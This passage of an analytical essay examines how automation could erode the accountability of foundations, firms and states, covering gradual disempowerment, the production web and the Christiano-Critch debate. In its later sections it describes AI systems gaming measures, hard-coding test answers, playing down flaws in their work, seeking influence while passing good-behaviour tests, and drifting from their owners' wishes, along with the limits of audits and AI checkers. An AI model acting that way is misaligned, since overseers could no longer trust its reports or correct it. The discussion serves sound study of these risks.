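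In another respect, the comparison with oil states may be too optimistic, since those states still need many people. They need soldiers, police officers and clerks, and engineers to keep the wells running, as well as foreign customers with jobs and cars. Every ruler of an oil state has needed at least some of these people.

In the change that Andersen and Ross describe, oil seems to have become politically harmful when governments began to keep the profits. The profits from automation would probably go to companies first, as oil profits did before the 1970s. If a state then relied on taxes from a handful of very rich firms, it would still collect tax, but from far fewer taxpayers. Ross's figures can't be used to predict how such a state would behave, because his measure combines taxes on company profits with taxes on wages and purchases.

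### Property that serves a purpose

A founder usually sets up a foundation by giving shares or money to a new legal entity and writing down the entity's purpose, such as paying for medical research. The founder generally cannot take the gift back. A board of trustees runs the foundation, and when one trustee retires, the others often choose the replacement.

An *endowment* is a pool of invested money whose returns pay for something, typically a university or a hospital, and it is often part of the institution it supports. A *perpetual purpose trust*, a newer arrangement, serves a goal instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries, such as a child with an inheritance, can sue if the trustee misbehaves. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this, so its founder usually names an enforcer, whose job is to hold the trustee to the purpose. In 2022 the family that owned the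 clothing company Patagonia put all its voting shares into such a trust.

Charitable foundations have a similar problem, because the founder may be dead and the people the foundation helps are often too scattered to sue. The law therefore makes a public authority responsible for supervising them. In American states this is usually the attorney general, who can ask a court to stop a transaction or remove a trustee. In England and Wales it is the Charity Commission, which has a few hundred staff to supervise about 170,000 charities. If a charity's purpose becomes impossible, for instance because the disease it was set up to fight has died out, a court can change the purpose, usually to a similar one.

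Johnson's *Global Philanthropy Report* (2018) counted more than 260,000 foundations with combined assets of over $1.5 trillion, mostly in Europe and the United States. The largest single pools of wealth have grown since then, according to their own accounts.

| Body | Assets | Who chooses the people in charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government Pension Fund Global (Norway) | More than 20 trillion kroner, about $2 trillion (late 2025) | The government, under laws that parliament passes |
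| Novo Nordisk Foundation (Denmark) | €142 billion (end of 2024) | The board itself for most seats, employees for some |
| Gates Foundation (United States) | $77 billion (end of 2024) | The board, which Bill Gates chairs |
| Harvard University's endowment (United States) | $57 billion (mid-2025) | Harvard's governing board, which picks its own new members with the consent of overseers whom graduates elect |

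Jensen and Meckling's reasoning about managers with small ownership stakes suggests that a foundation would be a poor owner of a business, because its trustees lose none of their own money when they waste the foundation's.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Many Danish companies belong to *industrial foundations*, whose main purpose is to preserve a particular business. Bosch in Germany, Tata in India and Rolex in Switzerland have similar owners. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundations sold their holdings less often than other owners, and their companies replaced managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer.

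Thomsen and colleagues think the absence of a profit-hungry owner helps explain this. Workers have reason to doubt a company's promise of steady jobs in return for loyalty if its owners could get rich by breaking it. Foundation trustees don't get rich that way, so the promise is easier to believe. A later review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), describes foundation-owned companies as responsible employers that pay well and fire people less often. It also warns that the model needs a climate of good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

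The results are evidence against the idea that a company without profit-seeking owners must soon fail. They are weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes the good behaviour. A founder who hands a company to a foundation has probably built a sound one and cares what happens to it, so the company might have lasted just as well in the family. Keeping the same manager for years can be a sign of patience, or of a board's reluctance to confront a manager who is doing badly. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped to pay for the research. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

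These companies lack accountability to shareholders, but they still answer to other people. Members of the founding family sit on many of the foundations' boards, and Danish law lets employees elect some of the directors at all but small companies. The companies also need customers, skilled workers and often lenders. A foundation-owned company without any of these people would be different, and Denmark has no examples.

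### The sale of Hershey

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left control of his company to a trust that pays for a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in the company's shares. If chocolate sales collapsed, the school would suffer, so the trustees decided to sell the company and spread the money across other investments. This was a sensible plan for a trust whose purpose is to support a school.

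The proposed sale alarmed the town because a buyer might close the factories, and the trust's purpose gave the trustees no duty to the people who worked in them. Residents and employees protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a local court to block the sale, and in September 2002 a judge temporarily did so. Two weeks later the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and abandoned the sale. Most of them soon left the board. The state legislature then passed a law that requires trustees in this position to consider how selling a major local employer would affect the community.

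Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale, then fell back to $65 when it was called off. After adjusting for wider market movements, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that the settlement left the trust about $850 million worse off than the sale would have. In their view, the official whose job was to protect the school's interests had sacrificed them to please voters.

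That criticism is fair if the share price captures what was at stake, but a factory town has interests that no share price includes. The criticism also shows that an elected politician, a judge and some angry neighbours settled the dispute, and that they put the town's interests ahead of those of the poor children, who had no votes. The charter didn't settle it, because it favoured the school and the conflict was between the school and the town.

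### Public investment funds

Norway's fund invests the country's oil revenue abroad. Oil revenue has propped up dictators elsewhere, but Norway's fund belongs to about 5.6 million Norwegians, in the sense that the government they elect decides what to do with it. Parliament passes the law that governs the fund. The finance ministry sets the rules for investing, the central bank carries them out, and a council on ethics advises on which companies to exclude. Under a budget guideline, governments aim to spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return, which is about 3% of its value a year.

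Citizens can't sell their share of a sovereign wealth fund or ask for it in cash, but in a democracy they can vote for a party that would run the fund differently. The fund is therefore about as accountable as the state that owns it. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs the national investment fund, and Saudis can't vote him out.

Malaysia's experience lies between the two. According to American prosecutors, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from the state fund 1MDB, whose advisory board was chaired by the prime minister, Najib Razak. The fund's directors and auditors didn't stop them. Journalists exposed much of the affair, and Najib removed the attorney general who was investigating it. But voters put his coalition out of office in May 2018, and a court convicted him two years later. Some writers propose much larger public funds as a way to share the income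 from AI, which the later section on remedies discusses. Anyone designing such a fund would have to consider how the state that controls it might misuse it.

### What holds an ownerless body to its purpose

Nearly all of the safeguards described here are people. The main exception is the written purpose, which a court can enforce, for example by stopping a school's trustees from spending its money on something unrelated to the school. But a charter leaves many decisions to the trustees, and how they decide depends on their decency and fear of embarrassment. A board that chooses its own successors can preserve those qualities for a long time, or lose them without anyone outside noticing.

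The rule that nobody may pocket the surplus also prevents some abuse without much supervision, because it removes the most common reason to cheat. It can't make a trustee care about the purpose, so the law relies on an attorney general or a judge to enforce it, and they rely on employees and reporters to uncover problems.

A large endowment depends on other people less than almost any other institution does. Investment returns fund it, and a small staff can manage billions. It has no customers who might leave and no large workforce that could strike. Like an oil state, it needs little from other people, so it matters more who directs it. If those people stopped caring about the endowment's purpose, the remaining check would be supervision by the state, which works only if the state's own officials still answer to somebody.

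## What automation removes from each line of accountability

Most checks on firms, states and foundations depend on people being able to refuse to work, pay, buy, fight or keep quiet. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken these checks in the economy, culture and the state at the same time, until people lose their influence and can't win it back.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that large social systems serve people fairly well today. Economies and states may be unjust, but they mostly produce things people want, such as food, housing and safe streets.

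Some political scientists doubt that ordinary Americans have much influence over policy even now. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most Americans disagree with economic elites or organized interests, they generally lose. Other political scientists answer that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies, so the majority often gets its way. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary people have less influence to lose, but automation could still remove what they have.

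These systems serve people partly because of explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because of implicit alignment. For example, a government that needs tax revenue and soldiers has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, even if its ministers don't care about either. Kulveit's later essay on objections to the argument, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, argues that civilization serves people mostly because they are useful.

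AI makes people less useful, first as workers and later as decision-makers, artists and companions. Implicit alignment fades because the systems no longer depend on people. Explicit control weakens too, since a shopper without wages has little to spend, and a voter has less influence when the government can ignore protests and strikes.

AI may also act on existing bad incentives more effectively. The delivery company already saves money when customers give up on refunds. A human clerk sometimes bends the rules for a customer in tears. An automated claims system could test thousands of forms and keep whichever one made the most people give up.

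Finally, losses in one area can cause losses in another. Suppose automated delivery companies pay most of a city's taxes. The city gives their vans priority on the roads, which makes the companies richer, and they spend some of the money persuading residents that the arrangement is good for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues think a process like this could become effectively irreversible.

Throughout all this, each AI system could do just what the organisation running it asked for.

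The claim about reinforcement is the argument's weak point, because links between the economy, culture and the state can also preserve a good situation, as when prosperous voters elect a government that protects their prosperity. The argument needs something that pushes all three in a bad direction at once. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit says the falling need for people does this.

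What automation removes is easiest to see in the economy and hardest to see in culture. The argument about culture is that a culture has so far had to keep its followers alive and productive to last. The Shakers, an American religious movement that forbade sex, dwindled to a handful of members. If machines could run a movement's farms and spread its message, it could grow even while its beliefs ruined the people who held them. But people would still have to find those beliefs attractive, and most people strongly want to live.

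### Workers and managers

A fully automated delivery company has no clerk who can refuse to write a false invoice, no driver who can tell a reporter about it, and no workers who can strike. Employees today expose about a sixth of large frauds, and the company would lose this means of detection.

An AI system might refuse to write the invoice if its developers trained it to. But unlike human clerks or drivers, who each decide for themselves, copies of one AI model would probably all refuse or all comply. If they refuse, the company can look for a model that doesn't. On the other hand, automated systems can keep a complete record of what they did, which would help an investigator who had the right to read it.

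Managers are harder to punish when they decide less. If the system chose the accounting treatment and the chief executive approved a summary, she can truthfully say she didn't know about the treatment. Prosecutors already struggle to prove who knew what in large firms, and automation could leave them with no guilty person. The state can still fine the company or close it down, and the law could make a named person responsible for whatever the system does, whether or not they knew about it.

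### Owners and customers

Suppose the delivery company's system makes 50,000 decisions a day about prices, routes, repairs and contracts, and a person needs five minutes to check one. Checking them all would take about 520 people working eight hours a day, which would cancel much of the saving from automation.

The board could instead have six people check a random 1% of the decisions. If the system makes the same kind of harmful decision ten times a day, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one within a month. But they have a 99% chance of missing a harmful decision that happens only once. The board could partly fix this by reviewing every contract above a certain size. It would still have trouble with harm that builds up from many small decisions that each look harmless, and with decisions the reviewers don't understand.

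Customers can still go elsewhere, but the effect depends on their share of the company's revenue. If households provide 80% of revenue, a boycott by a quarter of them costs the company 20% of its sales. If automated warehouses become the main customers and households provide only 5%, the same boycott costs 1.25%. Service to households might not get worse, because firms will serve small groups of customers at a profit, but households would lose much of their power to change anything else about the company.

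### States

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, argues that states also become less answerable. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" and argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them.

In Duvenaud's account, people without jobs would depend on payments from the state and have plenty of time to campaign for more. Governments tolerate protests that block roads partly because most people have to go to work the next day. He expects governments would restrict protest to survive if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do. They would also have less reason to let people move around and do business freely. Citizens might support restrictions on one another, because if the total budget for payments is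 fixed, a larger payment to one group means less for everyone else. He admits that this last point fails if people can persuade the government to increase the budget.

Wiblin saw a tension in this account, in which citizens lose their political power because they can make so much trouble. Duvenaud accepted that description. But the crackdown he imagines requires police and soldiers who will carry it out. A government with human forces would risk the fate of Ceaușescu, whose army changed sides. Automated forces would remove that risk, so this part of the argument depends on machines that can replace soldiers as well as office workers.

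His history is also open to dispute, and the research on oil states supports it only in part.

*How to Count AIs* takes the opposite view, that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI systems might do less economic harm than taxing workers, who may respond by working less. Both points are reasonable as long as the government obeys the law, but the government would have less reason to obey it once it no longer needed officials and soldiers who could desert.

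### What survives full automation

| Line of accountability | If machines do all the work | What its strength then depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers who refuse or report | Gone | Whether AI systems refuse or report in their place |
| Prison for managers | Mostly gone | Whether the law makes a person answer for the system |
| Customers who leave | Weaker | How much of total spending comes from people |
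| Lenders who set conditions | Survives where firms borrow | Whether the lender itself still answers to people |
| Taxpayers and soldiers who refuse | Mostly gone | How many of each the state still needs |
| Voters | Survives in law | Whether those who enforce the law accept the result |
| Owners with legal title | Survives in law | Whether owners can check the system and courts will back them |

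Automation weakens legal title least, because ownership never depended on the owner's work. A retired teacher can own shares in a delivery company without ever having driven a van. If shareholders want to replace the managing system, they can still elect a board that will do it, but they first need to notice that something is wrong, and they need a court that will enforce the decision.

### Why checking may fall behind

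*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, compares the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. In their model, the cost of doing the task falls as computers get cheaper and more knowledge becomes available to machines. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the *measurability gap*, and they predict that it will widen.

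Tasks fall into four groups, depending on how much they cost to automate and how much they cost to verify. Planning a delivery route is cheap to automate and cheap to verify, since the company soon learns whether the parcels arrived. It belongs to the "safe industrial zone". Negotiating a 20-year lease might be just as cheap to automate, but a person may need weeks to judge the terms, and the lease could take a decade to go wrong. It belongs to the "runaway risk zone". The other two groups are tasks that machines can't yet do cheaply, divided by whether people can verify them.

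This would explain why the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, pictures and short pieces of code. A user can see within seconds whether a picture is any good.

Firms may use AI in the runaway risk zone anyway, because other people bear much of the risk. Suppose an automated decision earns the delivery company $10, and one in 1,000 decisions causes $20,000 of damage, of which the company pays $2,000. The company then makes an average of $8 from each unchecked decision. A check that costs $5 and prevents all the damage would reduce that to $5, so the company skips it. Counting everyone's losses, however, an unchecked decision produces an average net loss of $10, while a checked one produces a net gain of $5. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the hidden cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. If enough firms act this way, the result is their Hollow Economy, whose goods and services do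 less and less of what people wanted.

They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. A dispatcher learns to recognize a bad schedule by making hundreds of ordinary ones. If AI takes the junior jobs, nobody gets that practice, and in 20 years few senior dispatchers will be left to supervise the machines. Today's experts may speed this up by writing down what they know, since their notes become training data for the AI that replaces them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes the same argument about junior jobs and compares the loss of skill to a debt, because firms save money now and lack skilled people later. Its example is software development, where AI output is still uneven and needs human judgment and maintenance.

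Using one AI system to check another is less effective when both tend to miss the same errors. If each system independently misses 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. But if the two were trained on the same data and miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. The owner may be worse off than with one system, since she now believes that only 1% do. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that AI checking will create false confidence for this reason.

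The warning is sound, but it doesn't rule out AI checkers. Directors who went to the same schools and read the same reports also share blind spots, and that doesn't make boards useless. Owners can buy a checker from a different developer, or plant known errors and count how many the checker finds. The larger uncertainty is whether checking must always take so much work. A mathematical proof can take years to find, but a computer can check it in seconds if it is in a suitable formal language. Many business decisions will never be that easy to check, but better records and tests could greatly reduce the work for some of them. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves recommend investing in such tools.

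### How much oversight is already automated

Fund managers handed over much of their voting long before AI could read company reports. Many follow the recommendations of proxy advisers, firms that study shareholder votes and advise clients on them. In 2018 the American Council for Capital Formation, a business group critical of these advisers, counted 175 asset managers, together managing more than $5 trillion, that had voted with the largest adviser at least 95% of the time.

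AI is now taking over some of the advisers' work. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for American votes. An internal AI platform would instead analyse information from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers. This could improve oversight, because the bank's own staff make the final decision and may get better information. But their decision could also become a formality if they accept nearly every recommendation, as many funds did with the human advisers.

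AI systems have also joined a few boards, mostly without much formal power. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, although Hong Kong law did not recognize it as a director. International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI system as a non-voting observer in 2024. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its system, SKAI, would have a vote. One vote among several does not give SKAI control of the fund, and all three organizations probably acted partly for publicity. A board gives up more control if it approves whatever its software recommends, even if it has no AI member.

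That kind of delegation is hard to measure. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Because the figure is a forecast and gives choosing a van's next stop the same weight as closing a depot, it shows little about how much control people have given up.

### Would owners lose control of obedient machines?

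Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of the argument. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but he doesn't see why AI systems would come to own anything. If machines do all the work without pay, all income goes to the people who own capital. Competition need not change this, because an owner can keep up with her rivals by letting her AI systems make money unsupervised, and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people.

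Davidson doesn't think this would turn out well for most people, because few of them own much capital. He expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated, but he doubts that the last few powerful people would lose control too. The leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies number only in the dozens. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, those systems would warn them that they were losing control, and such a small group could agree to stop it. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though the technical problem of aligning AI is solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

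Wiblin put a similar objection to Duvenaud, who replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He added that English kings once had great power but became figureheads. Duvenaud fears that people could end up as the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand. But he says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small share of its income forever.

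The aristocracy is a better comparison than the monarchy. Aristocrats kept their property rights but still fell behind because they owned the wrong things. Future owners of land or old companies could fall behind in the same way, although they would have AI advisers telling them what to buy. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradual drift. Parliament's side fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

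Owners would also depend more on the state than they do now. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no income if a government takes her shares or stops enforcing her rights. Ownership will therefore protect people only if the state protects owners, and it is unclear why a state that no longer needs most people would do so.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes a "shell game" in which people who study the economy expect the state to solve the problem, while people who study the state may expect culture or economic power to solve it. He grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, since states can, for example, regulate economies. But he objects that automation weakens all of these systems together, and that each time someone shifts the problem to another system, the system relied on last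 has to do more to solve it.

This is a good criticism of anyone who looks at one system alone, but it can also be used against the argument, which may rely on each system's failure to explain the other's. Someone who asks how shareholders would lose their money may be told that the state will stop protecting them, and someone who asks why the state would do that may be told that rich automated firms will control it. To make the argument convincing, someone would have to say which system fails first, while the others still work.

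### Whom the machines obey

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "aligned". Davidson imagines AI systems that tell powerful people the truth and do what those people want. An AI system could instead be loyal to an institution. Suppose a tax office has a system that pursues the office's targets. A new minister wants to collect less from poor households, and the system produces accurate reports on why this would miss the targets. It hasn't lied or broken a rule, but the minister now has to overcome her own department. Human officials resist ministers in the same way, so this objection doesn't apply only to AI. However, a minister can find allies among human officials because they have interests outside the office, such as poor relatives and their own eventual retirement.

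If the system obeyed the minister personally, she would not have this problem, but nobody in the department could stop her from abusing it. That would concentrate power, as Davidson expects. Avoiding both outcomes requires deciding whose instructions the system follows and who can overrule them, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

Davidson finds the argument most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, meaning it doesn't try to seize power but doesn't fully serve people either. He suspects this would not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment much faster than people can, so either they would solve the problem or something worse would be stopping them.

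He also tried to make the strongest case for the other side and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and using slightly misaligned systems brings a large advantage. People get used to letting the systems spend some resources on pointless goals of their own, and come to see this as fair to the machines. They lose control because they prefer comfortable advice and choose AI products that don't warn them where this will lead, even though honest advice is for sale. A few careful investors keep control of their money for a while, but even they have to use the misaligned systems to keep up.

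Giving up decisions is not always a loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger doesn't fly the plane, but she chooses where to go and can take another airline next time. Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* provides a good test of such a handover, which is whether people can still influence the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. An airline would fail that test if its passengers could never switch to another one or find out where the plane was going, even if the flight was comfortable.

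### Resistance, care and better oversight

People would probably resist these changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the gradual accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out the conflict that automation would provoke and people's responses to what they expect, as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organize against it while they still have jobs and can strike.

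Duvenaud doubts that voters could stop the process. He expects politicians to promise that AI will never take people's jobs, then find that competition with other countries makes the promise impractical to keep. He may be too pessimistic, since governments have restricted profitable technologies before, as Germany did with nuclear power. But Jedlička's point doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the people who resist can lose.

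A reader commenting on Kulveit's essay raised another objection, asking why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another reader answered that workers care about their relatives. Workers also expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Today's pensions and disability payments show that a society can support people it doesn't need, as long as those people have votes or somebody with influence cares about them. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if hardly anyone were economically useful.

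AI could also strengthen the lines of accountability that are weakest today. A fund manager might gain too little from careful voting to pay an analyst for a week's work, but might still pay $100 for an AI system to read every filing and compare the company with its rivals. Small shareholders could do the same. Davidson suggests that every citizen could similarly have an AI system to represent their interests in politics.

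These assistants could make owners and voters better informed than ever. But the assistants would still rely on what companies and governments disclose, and on developers who want them to be honest. They also wouldn't replace the clerk who refuses to write a false invoice, because a shareholder's assistant sees the accounts only after somebody has written them.

How much protection is enough depends on how strongly competition would push firms and states to act against people's interests. Davidson thinks human wealth, formal authority and well-aligned AI would together be hard to overcome. He wants people who disagree to give concrete examples of harms that competition would force on everyone, such as no longer growing food or releasing far more pollution. When he thinks through such cases himself, the pressure doesn't look strong to him.

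## Whether competition would favour firms that ignore human interests

The examples Davidson asks for already exist in some form. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic trader, each described how people could lose control of the world through ordinary competition. They then disagreed about whether competition alone could cause this.

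### What trial and error rewards

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A police force can count reported crimes, but not the crimes it prevented. A campaign can test a thousand messages to learn which one gets a voter to choose its candidate, but no such test will help the voter work out whether that candidate would bring about the society they want. Machine learning works by trying many things and keeping what scores well, so Christiano expects it to make people much better at reaching measurable goals than at reaching the goals they care about.

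Suppose the delivery company tells its managing system to raise customer ratings. At first the system delivers on time. Later it finds that it can also raise ratings by asking for them only after deliveries that went well. The board switches to a random survey, and the system learns that customers give higher ratings after a small discount. Christiano thinks people will keep up with such problems for a while, until fixing the measures becomes too complicated for human reasoning and they hand that job to machines too. In his scenario, investors still own shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to do something useful with the profits. Eventually their efforts have no real effect, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking otherwise. States that try to slow this process fall behind economically and militarily.

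Christiano's other concern is AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers keep the versions of a system that perform best in training, and a version that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gets deployed and trusted. Tests of good behaviour may not expose it, since passing them also helps it gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect them often is that influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right goals before it was capable enough to fake them.

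Influence-seeking systems would be useful and cooperative for as long as people could replace them. Christiano thinks this cooperation would probably end during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people can't recover.

Some of this has since appeared on a small scale. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program or playing down problems with their work. This is good evidence for the worry about measurement but weaker evidence for the worry about influence, because a system can cheat for a high score without having any goal beyond the score.

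Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, argues that Christiano's discussion of measurement doesn't make clear how likely a society that pursues the wrong things is to get stuck that way. If a society notices in 30 years that its measures were bad, and can still change them, the loss is limited to those 30 years.

### The production web

Critch's scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that advises managers. The software is good enough to manage staff directly, and companies that don't use it start to lose business. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another. A mine sells metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a builder, which builds a power station for the mine. After a few years, this *production web* can run without any outside input, and its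 human workers have retired with generous packages.

People benefit at first because the web sells them goods at very low prices. The low prices also make it hard to bring a competition case, since American antitrust cases mostly depend on showing harm to consumers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, all of which people need and machines don't.

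Critch tells several versions of this story, all with the same ending. They differ in whether AI takes over management or engineering first, and in whether companies abandon slow human banks or the banks automate to keep their business.

He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends to reach the same outcome no matter which people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. The person at the front may change several times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one friend not to go.

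In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. If one company slows down to consult its board, its customers move to a faster one, and the economy automates at about the same pace. Shutting down that company, or fixing its AI system, would therefore change little. Critch wants people to improve individual systems, but he thinks they also have to reduce the pressure and find ways for rivals to cooperate. He doesn't consider all such processes bad. For instance, he supports a proposal for companies that would compete to supply good regulation.

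A reader who admired the post objected that it assumes too much efficiency, since large companies can be wasteful for a long time and customers may turn against firms that automate too much. Productivity research supports the point about waste. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. If plants that differ this much can compete in the same industry, a company that is less efficient because it consults its board may also survive for a long time.

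The production web has nonetheless become a standard scenario. Grey and Segerie (2025) include it as one of two detailed forecasts in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. They write that risks of this type don't require any single AI system to behave badly, which is the claim Christiano disputed.

### Two firms with the same costs

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why a company would end up maximizing production if its AI system served its shareholders. Such a company can be fully automated, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them. He asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that competition may force firms to produce and invest, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds.

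Suppose two automated firms carry pallets between the same two cities. Each spends $80 per pallet and charges $100. Loyal Freight pays the $20 profit on each pallet to its owners. Stray Freight also has legal owners, but its managing system keeps the $20 and spends it on warehouses that nobody asked for.

If a price war drives the price down to $82, both firms make $2 per pallet. At $79, both lose $1. Loyal Freight is never at a disadvantage, because a firm pays dividends from its profit, after it has covered its costs. A customer comparing the two would see the same price and service.

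Stray Freight's one advantage is the cash it has kept. It could charge $75 for a year and wait for its rival to run out of money. But Loyal Freight's owners can put some of their dividends back into the firm, or borrow, if they expect to make money afterwards. Stray Freight could also grow faster by reinvesting everything, but Loyal Freight's owners can do the same.

So price competition alone does not favour the indifferent firm. Something has to make serving people more expensive than ignoring them.

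### Critch's answer

Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees, and that keeping it high takes time. He imagines a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may forbid one.

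In the freight example, suppose that having people approve its decisions costs Loyal Freight $5 per pallet, in salaries and delay. At a price of $100, it still makes $15 per pallet, and its owners may think approval is worth the expense. At $82, it loses $3 on every pallet while Stray Freight makes $2. If Loyal Freight carries 100,000 pallets a month at that price, approval turns a monthly profit of $200,000 into a loss of $300,000.

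People could lose control even if Loyal Freight stays in business. Its owners can stop approving decisions, which brings the cost back to $80. Both firms then survive, and no one checks either of them. Competition could produce nominal ownership in this way even if every owner disliked the result.

Critch also thinks it's dangerous to treat an almost perfectly aligned system as if it were perfectly aligned. Suppose each decision by the delivery company's system has an independent 99.99% chance of being what its owners would want. If the system makes 50,000 decisions a day, about five will be bad. The chance that it makes a million decisions, which takes 20 days, without a bad one is 0.9999 to the millionth power, or practically zero. How much this matters depends on whether the company can undo the mistakes. Five badly priced deliveries a day are a nuisance, but a single bad contract could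 permanently give away the owners' right to replace the system.

Christiano disputed that the system in Critch's boardroom was loyal. He would call it misaligned if it takes the owners' property, doesn't return it when they ask, and behaves otherwise only under daily supervision. He said a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent is a system that keeps people satisfied with each decision while drifting away from what they want. He also argued that a loyal chief executive would tell the board where things were heading.

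Another commenter suggested they might have different meetings in mind. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and skipping the meeting is mainly a failure to cooperate with rival firms. If correcting it takes a large part of the work that went into training it, the system was badly misaligned all along.

They also disagree about how much human values would handicap a competitor. Christiano thinks looking after people would use so little of a rich automated economy's resources that those who did it would hardly fall behind. His example is someone who saves 95% of her income when the average is 99%. By his estimate, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, although simple compounding gives a loss closer to a third. Critch agrees that supporting people would take few resources in the long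 run. He worries about the early years, when small advantages could let the least scrupulous parts of each company or country grow until it could no longer control them. He expects these parts to cooperate well with one another because their goals are simple, such as increasing production.

Christiano asked for a concrete case and didn't get one that satisfied him. He pointed out that American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product would do worse if they shared their discoveries freely than manufacturers that sold theirs. Critch answered that two monopolies might still charge each other less if both gained. But firms loyal to their owners could make the same bargain, so it doesn't explain why disloyal firms would outcompete them.

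Christiano has the better argument on the narrow question. Competition between equally capable firms is no reason for shareholders to lose everything, and Critch's scenario needs systems that are at least somewhat disloyal. But Christiano also said that buyers may be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that keep the board content and pass the best audits people can understand, so commercial incentives may not produce safe ones. Both therefore expect companies to use systems they shouldn't trust. Christiano would put more effort into making the systems trustworthy, and Critch into helping companies and countries agree to slow down.

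### When ignoring people pays

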